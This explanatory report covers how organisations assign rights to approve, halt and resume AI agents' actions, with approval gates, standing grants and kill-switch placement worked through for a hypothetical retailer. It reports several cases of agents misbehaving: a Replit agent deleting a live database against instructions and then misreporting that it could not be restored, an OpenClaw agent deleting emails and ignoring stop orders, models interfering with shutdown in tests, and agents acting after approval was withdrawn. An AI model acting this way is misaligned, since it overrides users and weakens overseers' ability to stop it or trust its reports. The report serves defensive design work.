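# Who may approve, halt or resume an AI agent's actions

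## The rights to approve, halt and resume

An AI agent is an AI model together with the program that runs it and carries out its requests to use tools. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and pay bills. An organisation can keep people in charge of an agent in two main ways. Pre-authorization requires a named person to approve specified actions before they run. Stop-go authority lets the agent act without asking, but gives someone other than the agent's user the right to halt it and to decide when it may restart.

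### From a request to a payment

A language model by itself only produces text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of an email, which the model can request but which goes out only if the program that holds the account sends it. Engineers call this program the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines it as the infrastructure that mediates "between model output and external action". The harness holds the credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open an account or service. The model's request is a tool call, a short structured message that names an operation and fills in its details. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails under which a model works and counts the tools separately, but here the word covers the whole program around the model.

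Each day, a hypothetical retailer's agent issues about 1,000 refunds of $150 each and five supplier payments of $200,000 each. When a customer asks for a refund, the harness passes the message and the order history to the model, which returns a tool call to refund $150 on that order. The harness sends the call to the payment processor under the company's credentials and returns the processor's reply to the model, which drafts a note to the customer. Supplier payments follow the same loop but start with an invoice and end with a bank transfer. Refunds make up more than 99% of the agent's payments but only 13% of the money.

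The company can impose both kinds of control in the harness, because the harness carries out the model's actions. The harness can hold a tool call until someone answers, and it can stop executing calls altogether. Neither measure needs the model's cooperation, but both assume that the model has no other route to the bank. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that some agents can also operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, which lets them bypass the controls unless the same rules apply there.

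### Three rights and their holders

The approver is the person who must consent before a specified action runs. The stop holder may halt the agent without asking anyone first. Someone must also have the right to let a halted agent resume. Stop-go authority covers both halting and resuming, and a company can give both rights to one person or split them.

At the retailer, the three rights could sensibly go to three people. The finance manager approves supplier payments because she knows the suppliers and the contracts. She goes home at six, so whichever operations supervisor is on shift has the right to halt the agent. The supervisor may not know why the agent went wrong and will be under pressure from customers waiting for refunds, so the head of risk decides whether it is safe to resume. The clerk who feeds invoices to the agent holds none of these rights. If the clerk could also approve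 the resulting payments, the company would breach separation of duties, the rule that the person who requests an action may not also approve it.

Zhu and Cai also distinguish the person or institution that grants an agent its authority from the operator who approves, monitors or takes over on that principal's behalf. They add that an available takeover button does not prove effective control. Perez defines a right to interrupt as settling who may stop what, under what conditions, and against whose objection. The last part matters if, for example, the supervisor halts the agent on a day when five suppliers are due to be paid and the finance manager objects. If no rule establishes whose view prevails, the supervisor may be unable to keep the agent stopped. Perez finds that writing on human oversight mostly passes over these questions because it studies the supervising person's role and treats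 stopping as one function among many.

The harness also has to verify who is giving the order. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent obeyed a stranger who had only changed their display name to match the owner's. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

### When nobody acts

The two arrangements differ mainly in what happens when people do nothing. If the finance manager and the supervisor are both away one Tuesday, $1 million in supplier payments stays in the bank and five suppliers wait, because those payments need approval. The $150,000 in refunds goes out whether or not they are correct, because refunds need no approval.

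*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human involvement by whether a process can produce an output without a person's contribution. If it can't, the person is a gate. If it produces the output by default and the person can only prevent, change or override it, the person is a switch. An influential older scale of automation places these roles at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer executes its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto. The scale treats this as one more step towards autonomy, but Baum and Laux argue that the person now has a different kind of role. The example of the absent finance manager suggests they are right, because without a response the action would not happen at level 5 but would go ahead at level 6.

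A product's approval step may in practice be only a veto. HiveMQ sells software that connects industrial equipment, and its agents can ask a person before they act. According to HiveMQ's documentation page *Set Human Oversight*, the customer chooses whether an agent whose request goes unanswered cancels the action, skips it for now, or runs it "as if a person approved it". By default, the agent runs the action after five minutes. A plant manager who receives these requests could reasonably believe that nothing runs without a yes, when under the default setting an action runs unless someone rejects it within five minutes. HiveMQ does advise customers to choose rejection for high-impact actions. *Faramesh* (2026), a research design for controlling what agents execute, also lets a timeout resolve a suspended action.

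Under stop-go authority, silence can count as consent only if someone could have objected in time. Burak Oktenli, writing about military systems for the Modern War Institute, argues that when an autonomous system finishes an action before its supervisor can intervene, the action in practice had no authority behind it. If the retailer's refunds run evenly around the clock, one goes out every 86 seconds. A supervisor who needs ten minutes to notice a fault and halt the agent would be too late to stop about seven refunds, worth $1,050. A supplier payment is a single tool call, so the full $200,000 would be gone before the same supervisor could act.

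A right to stop a system can also fail because the people who hold it don't use it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station and became caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Any of them was allowed to press the marked stop button, but none did. A transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

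Oktenli's remedy is for systems to "fail toward inaction" by holding a high-stakes action for a fixed time and aborting it if no authorization arrives. This is sound for payments but works less well when the proposed action is itself the safety measure, so somebody has to decide for each action which outcome is harmless. In one of HiveMQ's sample configurations, an agent asks permission to stop a production line that has failed its quality checks. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the software rejects the request and the line keeps running. The retailer would have the same problem if its agent needed approval to freeze payments to a supplier whose bank details had changed overnight.

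### What each person sees and what a mistake costs

The approver is asked about one proposed transfer, with a payee, an amount and an invoice, while the person who can stop the agent has to notice unprompted when to step in. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) treats this as the defining feature of supervision from outside, where the person's own judgment triggers the intervention. Its example is a Salesforce customer-service product in which supervisors read live transcripts of the agent's chats, see flags for customer sentiment, and transfer a chat to a human colleague when they think it necessary.

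Approving actions one at a time and watching a running agent can each miss problems. Forty refunds of $150 to the same bank account look ordinary one at a time, and only someone watching the stream can count them. Perez cites an experiment on this kind of gradual drift in which an automatic monitor flagged 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. But someone watching a thousand payments could easily miss a single altered account number on a $200,000 invoice. Both jobs are also demanding. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done. Someone watching a running agent faces reasoning text, tool choices and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully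 review them.

If the finance manager wrongly approves an action, the loss is limited to that action and is at most $200,000. If the manager wrongly refuses or answers late, one supplier is annoyed. The supervisor's errors are more numerous, and it is harder to put a limit on the damage. An unnoticed fault can keep causing losses until someone catches it, and for refunds these could reach $150,000 in a day. A needless halt delays about 42 refunds an hour and may leave payments half finished.

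Human approval also takes time. Approving every refund at one minute each would take nearly 17 hours a day, while spending ten minutes on each supplier payment would take 50 minutes. This difference in workload probably explains much of current practice. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of specifications for repeated agent work and found human approval in 36% of them, mostly where actions were destructive, financial, external or in live production systems.

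The two roles also differ in timing, since an approver can prevent an action and a stop holder can usually only cut short a series of actions. Baum and Laux add two more positions. A reviewer who reads yesterday's log can change only future behaviour, and a person who sets limits in advance shapes every action without seeing any. Standing approval, consent given once for a class of actions within stated limits, belongs with limits set in advance. If in January the finance manager approves all refunds up to $150, each such refund in June runs without anyone acting. Although this is called an approval, its effect on the June refunds puts it on the stop-go side.

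Approval leaves a record of every action, with a name and a time. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, find that the major platforms likewise let a paused agent resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. For actions that need a recorded human decision, HiveMQ suggests rejecting requests that time out, so that an unanswered request is recorded as a refusal. The right to halt leaves a record only when someone uses it, so a month without halts looks the same in the payment log whether the supervisor watched closely and found nothing wrong or nobody watched. Baum and Laux maintain that watching without intervening still has value, because the supervisor would have intervened if an action had been faulty.

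### What the loop labels leave out

Most discussion of these arrangements uses the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* defines a human in the loop as a person who approves every consequential action before it runs, and a human on the loop as a person who monitors through alerts or a dashboard and intervenes in exceptional cases. Under these definitions, the first phrase matches pre-authorization fairly well, and the second matches the halting half of stop-go authority fairly well.

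Other writers define these terms differently. Mitchell and colleagues trace "in the loop" to three traditions: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorizes; and machine learning, where the person's responses help train the system. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the phrase to systems that many others would call "on the loop", in which the AI drives decisions and people intervene selectively as supervisors, validators or points of escalation.

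Even a clear definition of "human in the loop" does not specify who the human is. The term applies equally to a retailer whose finance manager approves each transfer and to one where the clerk who entered the invoice gives the approval. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents typically send approval requests to their own users, which blurs the line between user and overseer. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to hold both roles, but they warn that someone who must act for a process to run is part of that process and may lack the distance to judge it. They propose an independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

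The labels also describe whole systems, although a person's rights can differ from one action to another. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm lane changes, can override the choice of route, and has no time to intervene in emergency braking. The retailer is "in the loop" for five payments a day and "on the loop" for a thousand, but neither phrase specifies who may restart the agent.

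### Holding several rights at once

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loops with five modes of human authority that a policy can switch on. The paper is about robots, but the modes also apply to payments. The last two columns below apply them to the retailer.

| Mode | What the person may do | If nobody acts | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-required | Confirm an action before it runs | The action does not run | Supplier payments |
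| Approval-on-escalation | Confirm high-risk cases only | Those cases wait and the rest run | A refund to an account that has already received several |
| Interrupt-enabled | Pause or stop at any time | The agent continues | The supervisor's right over all payments |
| Takeover-enabled | Assume direct control | The agent continues | The supervisor finishes a refund by hand |
| Review-only | Inspect afterwards | The action has already run | An auditor samples yesterday's refunds |

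One action can fall under several modes. A supplier payment may need the finance manager's approval and still be open to the supervisor's halt, which matters if the agent starts to send approved payments twice. Qin and colleagues tested a software version of this layering in 1,000 randomized simulated trials. Methods that only filtered actions beforehand blocked unauthorized ones about as well as the full system did, but they caught none of the violations that arose during execution, while the full system caught 61.3%. The 61.3% is weak evidence about real robots, because the researchers had set the detectors' average sensitivity at 60%. The filters' failure is more informative because it follows from their design. A check that ends when the action begins cannot catch what goes wrong afterwards, and neither can an approver who has already said yes.

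Products for individual users also combine the rights, usually in one person. In Plan Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent, the user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan before the agent acts, and can still intervene while the agent carries it out. OpenAI's Operator, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Having the same person approve and stop the agent's actions may suit someone working on their own files, but it is not a good model for a company's supplier payments.

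None of the five modes covers restarting. In Qin and colleagues' worked example, a person walks into a robot's workspace while it is fetching an object. The system pauses, passes to human supervision, and resumes "after clearance". The example does not specify who gives the clearance, so a retailer that adopted every mode in the table would still have to choose who may let its agent resume payments.

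## How approval before an action works

An approval gate is the point in the software where an action waits for the approver's decision. Every supplier payment at the retailer passes through one. Suppose that on a Thursday afternoon the agent reads a packaging supplier's invoice for $200,000 and works out that it is due.

### One payment through the gate

The agent first has to turn "pay the packaging supplier" into something a person can judge. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides for programmers, calls the result an intent, a short record of an action's targets, values, timing and assumed conditions that the agent prepares without executing anything. For this payment, the record lists the supplier, invoice number, amount, destination account and date, along with the conditions that the invoice is still unpaid and the account matches the one in the supplier records.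 If the agent skips this step and works from only a general instruction and the bank credentials, it settles these details while paying, and the finance manager has nothing to examine beforehand.

The harness then checks that the fields make sense, that the supplier and the invoice exist, and that this agent may request this kind of payment. UT Austin treats these checks as separate from whether a person has consented, because the company might still forbid a well-formed request about a real supplier.

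Next, the harness checks the request against a policy. An allow rule lets the action run at once, an ask rule makes it wait for a person, and a deny rule blocks it. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. The retailer could deny payments to any supplier missing from its records, ask about all other supplier payments, and allow refunds up to $150. If someone later added an allow rule for the packaging supplier, payments to it would still wait for the finance manager, because the ask rule matches first. To exempt the supplier, someone would have to narrow the ask rule.

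The rules have to be in code, since a model can ignore an instruction. UT Austin cites a July 2025 incident on Replit, a platform for building software, in which an agent erased a live database holding records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it had credentials for the live system and no program enforced that instruction. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those the user has ruled out in conversation. Anthropic warns that such a boundary can disappear when the program condenses a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

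Rules that match the text of a command can miss variations of it. In Claude Code, a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, misses the same command with an option between "git" and "push". The retailer's rules are more reliable if its agent can pay only through a payment tool with separate fields for payee and amount, because a rule can then check those fields directly.

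The supplier payment matches the ask rule, so the run pauses, perhaps for hours. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how this works in its workflow service, Step Functions. The workflow issues a token that stands for the paused step. An approval application receives the token, shows the reviewer the pending decision, and sends the token back with their yes or no. The application holds the credentials for resuming the workflow, so the reviewer doesn't need them.

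The pause for approval can fail for ordinary technical reasons. One AWS hosting service ends a session after 15 minutes if the wait blocks the agent's routine health signal. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, removed sessions in its July 2026 version. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a tool server that must remember something between calls now issues a handle, which comes back as an ordinary argument in a later call. Because models fill in those arguments, a server should use the handle to look up a stored approval and should not accept the handle itself as proof of approval.

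The approver then has to log in and see the evidence. AWS recommends showing the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences behind the same login as the approve button. For the packaging payment, the manager needs the invoice, the purchase order, and the account in the supplier records with the date it last changed. The agent's explanation is probably the weakest evidence, because a forged invoice that fooled the agent would also shape its explanation. The harness should therefore fetch the account details directly from the supplier records.

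Once the manager approves, the harness has to tie the decision to the exact payment. It uses a digest, a short string that a standard formula computes from the full record. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different string. Just before paying, the harness computes the digest again and refuses if it has changed, so the agent can't raise the amount to $210,000 after the manager approved $200,000. UT Austin's version stores the digest with the approver's identity, the time, an expiry 15 minutes later, and a random number that the harness accepts only once. The single-use number stops a faulty retry from paying the supplier twice on one approval.

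A digest can't detect changes outside the record. If the manager approves at 3:00 and the supplier replaces the invoice at 3:05 with a corrected one for $180,000, the pending payment still matches what the manager approved. So just before paying, the harness also checks that the invoice is still valid and unpaid, the account on file is unchanged, and the manager hasn't withdrawn the approval. If a check fails, UT Austin's rule is to stop and prepare a new request.

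After the transfer, the harness keeps a receipt that lists the approver, the digest, the rechecked conditions and the bank's transaction number. UT Austin advises checking the receipt against an outside source, in this case the bank statement, because the agent's own report is not evidence. For example, the Replit agent told its user that the database could not be restored, but restoring it worked.

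### When the facts change after approval

Failures at the last few steps have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had not covered, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten. The selection rules were narrow, so the 17 cases show that these failures happen but not how often. They suggest that whether the approver sees what will run deserves at least as much attention as how old the approval is.

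Santos-Grueiro also examined frameworks for building agents. LangChain and OpenHands run an approved call without rereading the approval or the state of the outside world. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties the decision to the specific call and a fingerprint of its arguments, which guards against a changed amount but not a replaced invoice.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice when they lose authority to act, using five models on 18 tasks. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held, and partway through the task the experiment withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. When nothing alerted the agents, all five models mostly made the change anyway. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30 of 36 runs, and the GPT model in 25. These totals overstate the agents' carelessness, because in some runs the agent could not have detected the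 loss of authority. But in 14 of the 36 runs the agents' reading tools could have revealed it, and Sonnet still went ahead in nine of those and GPT in eight.

An explicit notice almost eliminated the problem for the GPT and Claude models, but Qwen still completed 15 runs without authority and Gemma completed 10. A tool for checking the approval's status helped mainly the model that used it consistently. GPT checked in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell to two, while Sonnet checked in 12 and its total fell only to 22.

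In LangChain's approval flow, the model requests an action, and once approval arrives, the framework executes the call without running the model again. Even a careful agent therefore can't catch changes that happen during the wait. When Santos-Grueiro changed the underlying facts in that period, all 28 approved writes went through without valid authority. In matched runs, Santos-Grueiro added a check of the evidence just before the tool ran, which blocked all 28.

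A recheck by the harness still leaves a short gap before the payment goes out. Santos-Grueiro solves this by having the receiving service check authority and make the change in one indivisible operation. If a different system records the approvals, that system issues a single-use reservation for the exact action, and the receiving service uses it up as it acts. On average, selecting and checking the evidence this way added less than a millisecond to a process of about 50 milliseconds. The retailer could build this into its own payment service, but it can't make the bank consult the retailer's approval records, so some gap would remain between the retailer's last check and the transfer.

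Strict checks also refuse harmless actions. Santos-Grueiro's test policy tied each approval to a whole record, so a change to a field unrelated to the decision blocked the action. When models grouped two approved changes to one record, the first change invalidated the approval for the second. The retailer would have the same problem if each of its five payments depended on the exact bank balance at the time of approval, because the first payment would invalidate the approvals for the other four. Its conditions should require exact matches only for the payee, account, amount and invoice, and otherwise require that the account holds enough money.

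### Approving an action, a plan or a class of actions

Approving a plan can save the manager from answering five separate requests. How much the approval covers depends on how detailed the plan is. If the plan lists five invoices with their payees, amounts and accounts, the harness can compute a digest for each payment, and the manager has in effect given five exact approvals on one screen. The manager can also notice that two of the payments are for the same invoice, which is hard to spot one request at a time. If the plan is only "Clear this week's overdue invoices", the manager has approved a goal. UT Austin lists the belief that approving a goal also approves any reasonable way of reaching it as a common misunderstanding.

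Approving the same plan can also lead to different amounts of later supervision. When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can approve it and review each file edit by hand, or approve it and switch to auto mode. A company that records only "plan approved" would not know which option its employee chose.

Standing approval covers actions that nobody has yet proposed. AWS describes it as moving human judgment from each action to the moment of the grant. It recommends limiting each grant to a specific command, form of request or resource, making every grant revocable, and either excluding high-risk actions or having someone reconfirm them periodically. It advises against approving all future operations of a given type without limits.

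Standing approvals are easy to create by accident. When a Claude Code user answers a request to run a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same code repository. A user who only wanted to get past an interruption may therefore have approved similar commands for months. The corresponding answer for file edits lasts only until the session ends. Anthropic is stricter about permission that a user types into the conversation in auto mode. That permission covers one action unless the user grants it as standing, and the user has to name what makes the action dangerous, such as the code branch that a forced upload would overwrite.

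A limit on each action does not limit the total. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and identified limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unresolved gaps. If the finance manager approves all refunds up to $150 and sets no other limit, a faulty or manipulated agent could pay out $200,000 in 1,334 refunds without asking anyone. A safer grant would keep the $150 limit and add a daily limit of $165,000, a maximum of two refunds per customer per month, and an end date. The harness would have to keep the running totals, because no single tool call contains them.

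Agent payment protocols record these approvals in a signed form that outsiders can check. In AP2, a protocol Google introduced, the signed record is called a mandate. *Agents of Commerce*, which describes the original version, gives the example of a buyer who wants a particular running shoe as soon as it goes on sale. The agent asks the buyer to authorize a maximum price, a size and a colour in advance.

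AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes purchases with the buyer present from purchases without. A buyer who is present sees the final order and signs a closed mandate for that exact order. A buyer who will be absent signs an open mandate, which contains only constraints. The agent later assembles an order, signs a closed mandate with its own key, and submits both mandates. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the order meets the constraints, using ordinary program code without an AI model. A digest ties the mandate to the merchant's signed copy of the order, so the two no longer match if the price changes after signing. The buyer's consent screen must also work without an AI model.

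AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. It also bars the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, since otherwise the agent could use one consent to pay for several orders. The shopping agent is responsible for following this rule, although AP2 elsewhere treats it as a potential attacker. A merchant may not see what the agent has presented to other merchants, so the payment company is probably best placed to count how often an agent has used a mandate.

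### A user's yes and an approver's yes

If the clerk who fed in the packaging invoice clicks "approve" in the same session, the click confirms that the agent understood the clerk, but not that anyone with authority to risk $200,000 of the company's money has consented. Many products provide only this first kind of confirmation by default. The Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not prescribe how applications should ask, and letting the clerk deny the call would satisfy the recommendation.

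GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature of its platform, where teams write and store software. Administrators set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny", and a project may tighten its group's rule but not loosen it. The organisation decides which actions need approval, but the user receives the approval request. By default, writes and deletions need approval and reads do not, though a tool that no rule covers at any level runs without approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar prompts in its coding agent, Codex, which by default needs the user's approval to edit files outside the working folder or use the network.

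| Setting | Who answers | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab, "Always Ask" | The user | The action waits |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, Manual mode | The user | The action waits, but an unattended run denies it |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, auto mode | Usually a second AI model | The program denies the action |
| OpenAI's Codex, default | The user | The action waits |
| OpenAI's Codex, auto-review | A reviewer agent | The action does not run |
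| AWS Bedrock Agents, user confirmation | The application's user | The developer's application decides |
| AWS Step Functions callback | A reviewer the company chooses | The workflow escalates or blocks, as configured |
| HiveMQ, approval switched on, default timeout | A person using the platform | The action runs after five minutes |

Only the Step Functions arrangement is designed for a separate reviewer. AWS recommends Bedrock's yes/no confirmation when the user is also the approver. Bedrock can also hand the proposed call back to the company's application, and a developer could use this option to route the packaging payment to the finance manager. Either way, the company has to write the code that checks who is answering.

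In two of the settings, a model reviews actions in place of a person. Auto mode is now the starting mode for most interactive Claude Code sessions. It blocks certain actions by default, including deploying to live systems and merging code changes that no human has approved, and it returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. OpenAI's reviewer agent denies critical-risk actions and requires sufficient authorization from the user for high-risk ones. These reviews may well stop more bad commands than a bored user would, but they aren't pre-authorization, because no named person approves the action. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace review of sensitive operations.

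### Sorting by reversibility, size and reach

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* proposes three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. UT Austin uses five tiers, the lowest of which covers reading. Emails, grades and deployments need a person to approve the exact action, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure with extra logging.

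HiveMQ suggests judging how reversible an action is by asking how long it would take to restore the previous state and whether anything outside the system will act on the result first. A bank may be able to recall a $200,000 transfer, but a fraudster could have emptied the receiving account by then. A $150 refund to the wrong customer may be just as hard to recover, but the amount is small enough to let the agent issue it without approval.

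Reach is the number of people or systems that an action affects, and HiveMQ advises judging it by the widest possible effect. If the retailer's refund tool accepts a list of customers, it may normally send one refund at a time, but a mistake could send a thousand. The company can require approval only when the list has more than one customer, so ordinary refunds go through without it.

Sorting actions by type of tool is simpler but misses many differences in their consequences. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mouse click is trivial but can confirm a destructive operation. GitLab's division into read, write and delete would put a $150 refund and a $200,000 transfer in the same class. Codex always asks before a tool call that the tool's own description marks as destructive, so that safeguard depends on the tool's maker labelling it correctly.

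AWS's own guidance shows how much the choice of tiers matters. Its security guidance puts financial transactions in the tier that needs the strictest approval, so a person would have to approve all 1,000 daily refunds, but its reliability guidance would let a medium-risk action proceed with a notice. The security guidance also warns that sending everything to reviewers leads to rubber-stamping, so the retailer has good reason to allow ordinary refunds and require approval only for unusual ones.

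AWS also recommends that fixed rules make the final classification, because a model that reads the same invoice as the agent could accept the same forgery and mark the payment as low-risk. The rules can use changing facts such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies. HiveMQ lets a company route an action partly by the agent's reported confidence, so that a very confident agent faces fewer approval requests. Adding an approval when confidence is low seems reasonable, but an agent that has accepted a forged invoice may be very confident, so high confidence is a poor reason to remove an approval from a supplier payment.

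### When the approver does not answer

If the agent sends its request at 5:50 and the finance manager leaves at six without answering, the harness needs a rule for what to do next. AWS recommends notifying a second reviewer or escalating to management, and normally blocking the action if that fails too. According to UT Austin's slides, an unavailable operator must never count as permission. At the retailer, the request could pass to a deputy finance manager at seven and lapse at eight if still unanswered. The agent would then prepare a new one in the morning from current invoice data. The deputy must have the same authority as the manager, because a request passed to whoever was still in the office might reach the clerk who entered the invoice.

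HiveMQ's advice is more permissive. For agents that run overnight, it suggests letting an action go ahead if no one responds within a short timeout, but only if the action can tolerate running unapproved. It also suggests alerting someone on call or running the agent only during staffed hours. For supplier payments, staffed hours are the obvious choice, since few invoices need paying overnight.

A timeout can also be too long. HiveMQ warns that if the timeout exceeds the interval between the agent's runs, requests from several runs pile up. An agent that checks for unpaid invoices every hour could send the finance manager three requests to pay the same $200,000 invoice. Approving two of them would pay the supplier twice unless the harness rechecks that the invoice is still unpaid or refuses to open a second request for it. AWS advises monitoring the length of the approval queue, which would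 at least reveal the build-up.

The agent also has to respond sensibly to a refusal. In GitLab, an agent whose action the user rejects may try an alternative or stop. Santos-Grueiro gave the GPT and Claude models coding tasks in which the service refused to publish to the live system after approval had been withdrawn. The agents' instructions named a separately approved test system as the fallback, and they published there in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. An agent without such instructions might respond to a refused payment of $200,000 by proposing two payments of $100,000. If the retailer lets smaller supplier payments through without approval, its policy has to base the approval requirement on the total of all payments against the same invoice.

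## How an agent is halted

The retailer's agent must pass an approval gate to pay suppliers, but not to issue $150 refunds. If it starts sending wrong refunds, the loss depends on how quickly and completely the operations supervisor can halt it. Halting it completely is hard because the work is spread across a model at one company, a harness on a server, and a payment processor that may already be acting on the last request.

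### Telling an agent to stop

The simplest method is to type "stop" into the chat where the agent receives its work. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried this with OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she had told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main one. Yue used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on, and she wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini (Krebs on Security, 2026).

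According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes the larger inbox made OpenClaw condense the conversation. Condensing can erase a limit the user has set, as Anthropic warns about its own coding agent. That could explain why the agent began deleting, but not why her later messages failed to stop it. A chat message can wait unread while the harness works through a series of tool calls. Even when the model reads the message, Perez argues, an instruction is only one of the things that affect what the model does.

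In controlled tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a halt must not depend on the agent's cooperation. The supervisor's stop button has to act on the harness and on the payment credentials, through a login that the agent doesn't hold and can't change.

Separate safety software still needs protecting. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware an attacker had built to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe condition. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The retailer has the same weakness, even without an attacker, if its agent can edit the settings of its own stop button.

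### Six places to intervene

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent. The list isn't exhaustive, and none of the six stops everything.

| Place | What a halt there stops | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Tool calls already issued | The model's provider |
| The tool interfaces | Use of a particular tool | Retries, or another route to the same result | The company using the agent |
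| The harness's server | The program that runs the agent | A new copy started elsewhere | The company or its cloud provider |
| The model's servers | Answers to the harness's requests | The harness and the tool calls already issued | The model's provider |
| The processors | Computing, if someone can withhold access | Chips already in use, because export controls govern only their acquisition | The chip maker or a regulator |
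| The power supply | The equipment it feeds | Effects in other systems | A utility or data centre |

For the retailer, the tool interfaces matter most because money leaves through them. If the company revokes the credentials for refunds, the payment processor refuses the next request, whatever the model has written. But the harness may retry or find a substitute, such as a bank transfer or the processor's website, if the agent has access to either. The supervisor's button should therefore close every payment route at once.

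The retailer doesn't control the model or the servers it runs on. The provider could stop them, but other customers may be using the same model. The retailer can, however, cut its own connection to the model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, recommends this in interim guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the guidance to 20 August 2026 and notes that formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC advises that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may take more than stopping the agent's process. The organisation also needs controls that quickly restrict network access and break the link between the agent and the model.

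Cutting the link to the model leaves the harness with no new instructions, and cutting network access leaves it unable to reach the payment processor. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that the company needs to find out what happened. None of these steps recalls a request that has already gone out. A sensible order for the retailer would be to revoke the payment credentials first, then cut the link to the model, and stop the server only after saving its logs.

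The retailer does not control the processors. Perez describes proposals for chips that would keep running only if a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their authorization, so stopping them would not depend on somebody pressing a button. Perez also identifies a place missing from the six, the channel through which several agents communicate, which mattered when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

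### How much to halt

A halt can cover one action, one run, one agent or all of a company's agents. A run is one piece of work from start to finish, such as handling one customer's claim. If a single refund looks odd and hasn't gone out yet, the supervisor can cancel it. If a customer's messages seem to have manipulated the agent, the supervisor can end the run. If the agent has sent wrong refunds to many customers, the supervisor should halt the agent. If several agents rely on the same corrupted records, the supervisor should halt them all.

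A narrow halt disrupts less, but the supervisor has to know where the fault is. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several agent frameworks. Apart from those that stop everything, each control acts on a single call, message, task, run or handoff between agents. None of them identifies which other agents have used a bad output. Suppose an agent that reads supplier emails has written a fraudster's account number into the supplier records. Halting that agent won't stop the payment agent from using the number in its next transfer.

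Halting everything can be difficult too. A2A, a protocol through which agents from different makers pass work to one another, lets an operator cancel tasks only one at a time and doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has no stop or cancel command in the version that *Airlock* examined, only limits on time and on the number of steps. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a person can stop the whole runtime, but agents that have already received messages continue. A retailer whose agent hands work to other agents would have to check that its stop button halts them too.

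A helper may also serve more than one agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) discusses a shared worker whose authority comes from two independent sources. If the retailer's refund agent and its warehouse agent both use a helper that looks up orders, shutting down the helper would also interrupt the warehouse. Leaving it running could let it finish refund work under authority the company has withdrawn. Zhu and Wang propose ending whatever the helper was doing for the refund agent and letting it continue only on work that the warehouse agent's authority supports by itself.

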